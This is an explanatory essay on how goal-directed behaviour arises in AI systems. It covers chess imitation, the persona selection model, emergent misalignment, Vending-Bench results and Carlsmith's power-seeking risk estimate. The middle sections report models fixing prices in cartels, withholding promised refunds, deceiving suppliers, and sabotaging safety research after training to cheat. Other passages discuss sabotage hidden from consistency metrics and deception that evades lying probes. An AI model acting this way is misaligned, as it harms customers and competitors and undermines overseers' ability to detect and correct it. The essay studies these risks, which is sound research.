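### Copies that play better than their sources

A model trained by imitation can also outplay the players it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers to continue written records of chess games from Lichess. The records included the moves and results, but not board positions or player ratings. Three models were trained separately on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

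They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each move in proportion to its probability. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature 1 can't be enough if every player contributes equally in every position. A perfect imitator of k players then has the average of their policies, and its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

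$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Lowering the temperature turns this average into a plurality vote. Suppose players find the right move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise choose among six bad moves, each 10% of the time. At temperature 1, the imitator also finds the right move 40% of the time. Near 0, it finds it every time, because no single mistake is as common. But if the other 60% all take the same poisoned pawn, the imitator makes that blunder every time near 0 and does worse than the players it copied.

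Positions after about the 16th move rarely occur twice in the data, so for most of a game the vote can't be a literal count, and the model has to generalize from similar positions. In the weakest model's games, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was much larger in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

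The third model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with more random errors, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. The stronger group's moves were less varied, which fits this explanation. The network that copied Stockfish had even less to gain from a vote because it learned from a single, much more consistent source.

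*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote about a made-up world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. A vote doesn't help if experts share a misconception, but a model can still do better than any of them if those who know a subject write about it more often. A model might also combine facts that no single expert knows together, which would go beyond removing errors. Zhang and colleagues, however, say their chess results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

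### Whether inconsistent errors are reassuring

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The chess results offer a possible reason for caution about this prediction. A majority vote removes the kind of error that error-incoherence measures, so inconsistent errors may be the easiest to fix.

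The researchers showed this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. If the larger network in the earlier example averaged nine runs, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and its total error from 10 to 2. Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent in most models, perhaps because the models corrected more of their mistakes. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't average its actions because it can't undo them and start again. It could still compare several plans before acting on one.

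Another problem is that variance between runs doesn't show that each run lacks a goal. Take a test that a model either passes or fails, as in the researchers' programming tasks, and let p be the share of runs that fail. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

A model that behaves well in 95% of runs and carries out the same well-planned sabotage in the other 5% has an error-incoherence of 95%. The author who replied to RobertM argues that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome people don't want. That is true only if the model acts against people in most runs.

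RobertM makes a related point with a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it hits its target almost perfectly, and that target might be harmful. The author replies that this would still be a better position to be in, because any goal the model hadn't been trained to pursue would vary between copies and over time. The author makes an exception for a model trained directly to pursue a harmful goal.

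Hägele and colleagues also make a more theoretical argument. They call language models dynamical systems, meaning that each output shapes the next, and argue that optimizers are a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems. RobertM's post answers that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training produces reliably. One of the paper's authors accepts this and says the point was that every useful property takes work. On that reading, the argument gives no reason to expect training to fail at producing optimizers, especially when companies are working hard to make models succeed at long tasks.

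The authors conceded that the word "coherence" had misled readers. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this measure combines different problems: losing track of something the model read much earlier, failing to look for information it needs, and having poorly calibrated values. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the model decides. If the error disappears, the model had a suitable goal but had lost track of the information relevant to it.

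The most serious limit on the reassurance is one that Hägele and colleagues raise themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first term is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what people intended. Greater capability should reduce the first term and the variance, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the second. If engineers want a network to reach 0 but mistakenly train it on an optimizer that converges to 5, a perfect copy ends at 5 every time. Its variance is zero, its squared bias is 25, and its error-incoherence is zero. Hägele and colleagues therefore think badly chosen training goals deserve relatively more attention. They believe their tasks had no meaningful error of this kind, so their measurements don't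 cover this case.

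## Goal-directed behaviour through simulated characters

A network that copies one optimizer can pick up only that optimizer's target. Language models learn from text by millions of people with different aims, and much of that text is about other people, real and invented. The text contains no single aim for a model to copy, but a model can learn how people pursue various aims and apply this to whichever character the current text calls for.

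### Linda, David and the next sentence

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates goal-directed behaviour by a simulated character with a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her friend and former colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice-president. She doesn't know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. When she asks, he chooses to help himself and gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance.

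To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what each person knows and wants. Linda asks because she thinks David is on her side. David avoids an open refusal, and a weak reference gets him what he wants at little risk. If Linda had found out about his plans, she would probably have asked someone else. One story doesn't prove that the network represents any of this, since a colleague betraying a friend is a stock plot. But text contains far too many combinations of people, aims and circumstances for a model to store a continuation for each, just as chess has too many positions for Shannon's dictionary.

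Andreas made the general argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A large collection of text contradicts itself constantly, but each author is fairly consistent. A model can therefore predict better if it infers from the opening sentences what the author believes and wants. If x is the text so far, y a continuation and c a possible author or character, the model's prediction is a weighted average over characters:

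$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the network from its characters more sharply, attributing any goals to the characters alone. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which determine how a chess player's hand moves but have no goal of winning.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea of simulated characters to chatbots and pointed out that a chatbot may not settle the details of its character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person who has thought of an object is committed to it. If a user has a chatbot regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. The chatbot may therefore never have settled on an object, even though it played someone who had one in mind. A character's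 goals may likewise stay open until the text specifies them.

### From a predicted plan to real actions

None of this requires the model to prefer one outcome over another. Suppose someone connects the story about David to a real email account, using a program that sends whatever David writes and adds any replies to the text. The model predicts the lukewarm reference, and the program sends it. If the employer writes back to ask about Linda's leadership, the model predicts what an ambitious and cautious David would probably write next, perhaps praise for her punctuality. Linda loses the job because of these emails, just as she would if a human rival had written them.

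This system steers toward an outcome in the sense of statement (c), because David adapts when circumstances change. It has no search program, and the network may or may not contain anything like a search. The predictor contributes to David's success only by predicting what he would do. If the story had introduced him as a loyal friend, the same weights would have produced a warm reference. Inspecting the network for one fixed goal would therefore miss the goal that matters, which depends on the character.

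### The Assistant as a character

Chatbots put this ability to use. A developer formats the text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. The persona selection model makes two claims about the result:

1. During pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs.
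2. Post-training, the later stage that makes it a useful product, refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and this is mainly who users interact with.

If both claims are right, people can predict much of what an AI system will do by asking what a character with the Assistant's traits would do. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how complete the explanation is.

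Some of the evidence is behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded that answer. Both examples fit a character drawn from existing text, although a model that merely repeated common phrases could also write "our ancestors".

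Activity inside the networks provides stronger evidence. Anthropic describes a study that mapped the characters several open models can represent and found a pattern of activity linked to Assistant-like behaviour. The same pattern exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In another study, Anthropic found that a pattern for an "evil" character becomes active before the model begins an evil response, so the pattern can be used to predict which character is about to speak.

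Other behaviour looks much less like a person's. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one model rejected "3 + 5 = 8" and then accepted it in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network that is simulating the Assistant badly, like an actor given contradictory directions. This is plausible, but almost any strange result could be explained the same way. Experiments that change the training data and check whether the character changes test the theory more strictly.

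### What insecure code implies about its author

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. Nothing in the data concerned AI or harming people. On a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

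The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same kind of insecure answers produced almost no misalignment. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar result with Claude. Training the model to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but this did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat.

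On the persona account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. One critic objects that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that weighed the evidence properly should conclude that the Assistant is careless. How many examples there are makes a difference here. The odds that the author is malicious rather than careless change with each security hole according to Bayes' rule:

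$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{hole})}{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{hole})} = \frac{P(\text{hole} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{hole} \mid \text{careless})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{careless})}$$

Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, a careless one leaves a security hole in 30% of answers, and a malicious one does so in 90%. Each insecure answer triples the odds that the programmer is malicious, so after seven in a row the odds are 2,187 to 1,000 in favour of malice. When the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

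Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly. After 6,000 examples, Bayes' rule would leave no doubt about malice, but the model still answered most of the questions normally. The critic also suspects that supporters would have found a way to explain the opposite result. This objection is weaker for a related experiment, in which a model learned to use outdated names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

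Researchers found that a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o had become more active after the model was trained on bad code. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have made an existing kind of character more prominent.

If the Assistant draws on characters in the training text, descriptions of AI in that text should affect it too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI. The models behaved worse when trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not eliminate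 them.

Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), worked with older Claude models at a later stage of training. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results in separate audits. These results fit the persona account, since a model that learns what sort of character it is playing should apply what it learned in new situations. They also fit the more ordinary explanation that varied training material teaches more general lessons.

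### The network, a router or the character

There is evidence that characters matter, but it doesn't settle whether they are the only source of goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question.

The "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster in horror fiction, is at one extreme. It holds that the network has its own, possibly quite alien, goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. If so, studying the Assistant would be a poor guide to what the system might do in an unfamiliar situation. On the operating-system view, only the characters have goals. The network runs the characters as a computer runs programs, and post-training changes them or filters their output without adding a separate agent.

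The router view lies in between. Post-training may teach the network a simple way of choosing which character to play, and the choice itself can serve a goal. Take a chatbot whose developer trains it to keep users engaged, and suppose it can play a patient tutor, a gossip and a flatterer. For a given user u, the router picks the character with the highest predicted engagement:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_c\ \hat{E}(\text{engagement} \mid u, c)$$

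Suppose a system simulates whichever character it predicts is most likely to get another message from the user, and the predicted chances are 40% for the tutor, 75% for the gossip and 60% for the flatterer. It simulates the gossip until the user tires of gossip and that chance falls to 30%, then switches to the flatterer. The tutor wants the user to learn, the gossip enjoys a good story and the flatterer wants to be liked. The system as a whole pursues a longer conversation, and changes methods when one stops working, even though none of the characters has that goal.

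The router in this example compares predicted outcomes, so it performs a small search over characters. Training could replace the comparison with a learned heuristic that switches to flattery when the user's replies get shorter, and users would notice little difference.

A router can also deceive people without playing a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob for those questions because he honestly doesn't know. A probe that detects lying characters could miss the switch. Testing such a probe on both kinds of model would show how often it does.

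Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude. Its goal should be easy to guess from the training, it may work poorly in unfamiliar situations, and whatever it selects will still act like some character. They don't claim these are the only possibilities, and more outcome training might produce a router somewhere between a simple switch and a shoggoth.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, since a network with strong goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them outside conversations, but it doesn't settle the matter.

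Another test found preferences that a pure predictor should not have. In the prompt, a user told Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and ask it to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The model then completed the user's own sentence announcing the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually stayed close to even odds. Post-training must therefore have changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it simulates.

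### A cartel of vending machines

A simulated business gives a more practical test of the persona account. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines in the same place. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the benchmark in February 2026, and some of its methods would be illegal in a real business.

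Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 quotes a message in which the model asked a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, prices it was already coordinating with another competitor "to avoid a race to the bottom". *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude World's summary of the Andon Labs results, reports that all three rivals joined. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't pay it. Its written reasoning went back and forth over the value of the money, the risk of bad reviews and the time needed to answer more emails. Time was scarce in the simulation, so the calculation was sensible as well as dishonest.

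The model was therefore comparing outcomes, at least partly in plain text. This was encouraged by its prompt, in which it was instructed to "do what it takes to maximize profits", with its bank balance as the only measure of success. On the persona account, the model predicts what its character would do in that position, and a trader given those instructions might well fix prices.

The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because later models behaved differently on the same test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and no longer lied about refunds. The next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to some of the earlier behaviour. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With so few runs, a gap at least this large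 would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the models were equally likely to collude.

Fable 5's reasoning looks a lot like that of a person making excuses. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. One would expect a human-like character to have uneven scruples, whereas a system that only maximized profit should commit fraud whenever that was profitable. Andon Labs speculates that the model may instead be avoiding the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect.

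Training on results could also explain the behaviour, and this is compatible with the persona account. If training rewards hard bargaining, it may make the Assistant a harder bargainer. It could equally have built a habit of trying whatever raises the score, regardless of character. The transcripts would look the same in both cases. Anthropic found no evidence of hidden goals in Opus 4.6, including when researchers had the model write as characters other than the Assistant, but this doesn't rule out such a habit.

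Collusion was also unnecessary for a high score. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 without colluding, compared with about $8,018 for Opus 4.6. All three newer models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

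### When role-play has real effects

An obvious defence of Opus 4.6 is that it was playing a game. It referred to "in-game time" and called the year a simulation. Lying is part of the board game Diplomacy, and people don't think less of an honest person for playing it well. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that success in a simulation does not prove a model would act the same way in a live business.

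The models sometimes gave this reason themselves. Opus 4.8 wrote that price coordination was "allowed in this sim", and Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. These statements may be excuses that don't reflect what caused the behaviour. But beliefs about being in a test do seem to affect what models do, and not always for the worse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

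Whether the model was playing a role makes no difference to the people its behaviour affects. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricks a user into sending real money, the user would take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a part. The same applies to a customer who never gets a refund.

The defence also assumes that the model can tell a game from reality. Anthropic says that when the 2026 security tests led Claude to real systems, Claude treated them as part of the exercise. The fictional frame did not protect the owners of those systems, whatever the models believed.

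Role-play matters for predicting and changing behaviour. If a model colludes only when it thinks it is in a game, clear signs that the stakes are real should stop it, and better training on when such signs count could help. If training on results has reinforced a habit of colluding, those signs may have little effect. Clearer evidence that the stakes were real did little to stop Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's reruns, which weakens the defence that a model colludes because it thinks it is playing a game. A direct test for price-fixing would have a model run the same business twice, once with instructions to make as much money as possible by any means and once with ordinary instructions, and vary how real the customers seem in each.

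### What limits a simulated planner

A character can't plan better than the network that simulates it. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C and so writes a brilliant scientist who makes the same mistake. A model prompted to play as the world's best chess player still computes its moves with the same layers. The limits on silent planning in a forward pass therefore apply to characters too.

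The training text loosely limits the plans a simulated character can produce. A model that predicts what people would write tends to produce plans that people could have thought of, so having it imitate an ordinary person carries roughly the same risks as employing one, except that copies can work much faster and in far greater numbers. However, some chess models have outplayed the people they learned from, and training on task success can push a character's abilities further.

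Outcome training could also make characters less useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Chess networks learn to pursue wins through self-play without any human character, so this kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour without one. Marks and colleagues still expect language models to reuse characters, because this is easier than building a new source of agency and because developers mostly train the models on conversations that a helpful person could have. They compare this reuse to the way evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

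This argument weakens when the training tasks no longer resemble anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Marks and colleagues had the impression that characters became no less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they did not measure this. The Assistant might also remain a character but change until it resembles nobody in the training text. Knowledge of how people behave would then help less and less in predicting what it will do.

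## How the assumption enters estimates of catastrophic risk

The Sokoban agent reroutes a box around a new wall, and a simulated trader can form a cartel, although neither runs a search program. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI usually concern systems that plan, so estimators have to decide which systems count as planners and how much risk to assign to the rest. An estimate that counts only systems with a search program, and assigns zero risk to the rest, may leave out most of the AI systems that people build.

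### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the best-known estimates of the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith sets out the estimate premise by premise, so readers can see where an assumption about search would enter. Carlsmith considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Their models of the world are good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. They also engage in agentic planning, meaning a system "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives" and does so "on the basis of models of the world".

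Carlsmith is explicitly "not imposing any specific constraints on the cognitive algorithms", even though his description sounds like search and his standard example is a person planning a trip, who uses a model of the world to pick actions with good results. A system qualifies if its workings are close enough to such planning that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it plans. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the argument notes that this "does not need to be a literal planning algorithm". The system also doesn't need an explicitly represented objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require in their definition of an optimizer. It may plan only in some circumstances, and it may consist of parts that don't plan.

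Carlsmith also points out that all complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps. A behaviour produced by heuristics may therefore still count as planning.

This definition is closest to the behavioural meaning of "cannot search over outcomes", out of the three possible meanings. AlphaZero meets the definition, while thermostats and bottle caps do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether GPT-3 or AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, meets it. Shannon's dictionary is hard to classify because it has no model of the world, but anyone who assumed it planned would predict its moves correctly as long as the rules of chess stayed the same.

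A system that only writes a business plan doesn't qualify, because it doesn't choose its words to make the business succeed. A model that has access to email and plays an ambitious character is harder to classify, since the character's plans have real effects.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
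|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
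| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. They are now mostly of historical interest. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so someone today might treat the first two premises as settled. Leaving the other four alone would then give 9.9%.

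An assumption about search would enter at the second premise of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith gives that premise a 20% chance of being false, partly because networks that do not plan in the sense that matters for prediction might perform most of the important tasks. The main argument for the premise is that planning is useful for many tasks. Carlsmith gives less weight to the possibility that planning arises as a by-product, for instance when a network trained only to predict text learns to plan internally without its designers noticing.

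Suppose a reader counts only systems that run a search program and so lowers the second premise from 80% to 30%. The product falls to 1.9%, but the world is no safer, because the excluded systems have only been left out of the calculation. Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound because it omits some cases, such as a system that falls outside the definition but still seeks power, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for them.

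### Assigning zero risk to the rest

A simpler calculation shows how much can depend on the excluded systems. Let s be the share of advanced systems that search over outcomes, and R the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. Among the other systems, let h be the share that learned to plan during training, without anyone noticing, and are just as dangerous as the ones that search. Let q be the risk from the remainder. A system picked at random then has a risk of

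$$sR + (1-s)\,\big[\,hR + (1-h)\,q\,\big]$$

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. In each row, 30% of systems search, and those systems carry a 20% risk.

| Assumption about the other 70% | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None carries any risk | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6.0% |
| Each carries a risk of 5% | 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 40% hide learned planning and carry the full 20%, and the others carry 5% | 0.06 + 0.28 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.05 | 13.7% |

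The total more than doubles although the risk from systems that search stays the same. The effect is larger when fewer systems search. If only 10% do, the total is 2% under the first assumption and 11.9% under the last, almost six times as much. As developers replace search programs with trained networks, an estimate that ignores the networks may fall while the actual risk stays the same or rises.

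The experiments on learned planning give no values for h and q. Researchers have found such planning in tactical chess positions, in box-pushing puzzles and over a few words of text, but none of these involves anything like taking power. The last row also rests on the assumption that learned planning is as dangerous as programmed search. The Sokoban agent's planning fails on large boards that a search program could solve with enough time, so a figure below 20% might be fairer for networks like it. Setting both h and q to exactly zero, however, requires confidence that no system without a search program could be dangerous, and there are at least two arguments against that.

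### Capable agents with the wrong goal

One argument is that a network can learn to skilfully pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers tested the trained agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

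The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. Their formal definition depends only on behaviour. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. One probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely that record would be if the agent were pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The other, p_dev(τ), is how likely it would be under an arbitrary policy, averaged over many of those. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward in a new setting and, on average,

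$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The definition doesn't mention search. The CoinRun agents were feed-forward networks with no search program around them, and the experiments didn't examine whether the networks did anything like search internally.

The researchers found similar failures in other games. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

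The example most like power-seeking is a maze with keys and chests, in which an agent earned rewards only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent treated keys as a goal in themselves. It often gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

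Varying the training by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the test levels, without rewards there. The researchers found these remedies easily because they knew which two goals the training had failed to separate. Developers of a system that does thousands of different tasks may not know what to vary.

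The experiments are also weaker evidence of dangerous goals than the term "goal misgeneralization" suggests. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, "move right" described what the CoinRun agent had learned better than alternatives such as "move to the wall". An agent can run right and jump over obstacles without representing the end of the level. A dangerous system would need both a wrong aim and the flexibility to pursue it when its usual method fails. The CoinRun agent was competent and had the wrong aim, but nobody showed that it would find another way to the end if running right stopped working. The Sokoban agent does find other ways, but its aim is nearly the one its training rewarded.

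### Why many decision rules keep options open

In the other argument, Carlsmith expects misaligned planners to seek power because money, computing resources and continued operation help with almost any objective. Carlsmith also sketches a version that doesn't mention goals or planning. If a system reliably produces an outcome in many complicated circumstances, and its behaviour carries over to new circumstances where gaining power would help produce that outcome, we should expect the system to gain power. Carlsmith considers this version weaker, particularly if training also discouraged any power-seeking that people could see.

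Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem that supports part of this reasoning. Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that optimal policies tend to keep their options open for most reward functions, and the theorem extends this result to decision rules that are far from optimal.

Their example comes from Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Suppose a game can end in only three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, he dies at once. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Give the three endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

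| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

A player that always picks the best ending goes left in two cases and right in four. Going right counts as seeking power here only because it leaves more endings available.

To generalize this, let θ be the setting that controls a decision rule, such as a list of values or a reward function. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the rule leads to an outcome in the set A, and f(B | θ) the same for the set B. The rule is retargetable if each setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and no two of the settings that favour A share any of these. In the table, n is 2, since swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes that fruit the best ending. The theorem states that,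 among all the rearrangements θ′ of any setting,

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\ \ge\ n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}$$

where # means "the number of". The proof is a matter of counting. Every setting that favours A comes with n settings of its own that favour B, so there must be at least n times as many of those.

The theorem also covers decision rules that don't maximize anything. For example, a player controlled by a dial numbered from 1 to 6 might go left on 1 and right on every other number. This player is just a table with six entries, but the theorem applies to it, and it survives on five of the six settings. The condition also holds for a player that picks one of the three endings at random, since it survives two-thirds of the time whatever the setting, but not for a player that always goes left.

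With a trained network, the setting is the reward function and the decision rule is the whole training process. The theorem can apply even to amortized policies with fixed objectives, because developers can retarget the training process by training another network on a different reward. Turner and Tadepalli compare two training methods on the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early DeepMind method, can't produce an agent that leaves the first room, so changing the reward can't retarget it to outcomes elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much more of the game and is therefore probably far easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

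The theorem counts settings but gives no probabilities. Developers don't choose a reward function by shuffling values at random, and if they deliberately choose one of the few that favour shutting down, the number that favour staying on doesn't matter. The random player survives most of the time without any inclination to do so, so "tends to seek power" may mean very little.

The conclusion also depends on what is being retargeted. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A rule that is retargetable over first moves favours the four fatal moves in most settings. A rule tends to favour survival only if it is retargetable over final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this limit, and they don't claim to have proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Their theorem removes one reason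 for setting the risk at zero, which is the belief that only optimizers have such tendencies. It gives no basis for choosing any other number.

### Imitation, familiar situations and degrees of planning

There are also reasons to think that many systems without explicit search are less dangerous. For example, Steven Byrnes makes an exception for imitation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He argues that methods that find whatever actions best achieve an objective turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", but that a system that copies people does not do this by default, because most people are not ruthless. Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all of their abilities from imitating text, and cites Yue and colleagues' work on outcome training as evidence.

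The exception depends on imitating people, so it should not cover a network that copies Stockfish, which optimizes only for winning.

Byrnes is nevertheless very pessimistic. He doesn't think imitation alone can lead to superintelligence, so he expects developers either to turn to some other kind of AI or to make language models choose actions by their consequences, and he considers both paths dangerous.

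In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks how they could develop new sciences and technologies, as humanity did. They would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so they would have to choose based on results. Over time, those results would matter far more than the human text the models started from.

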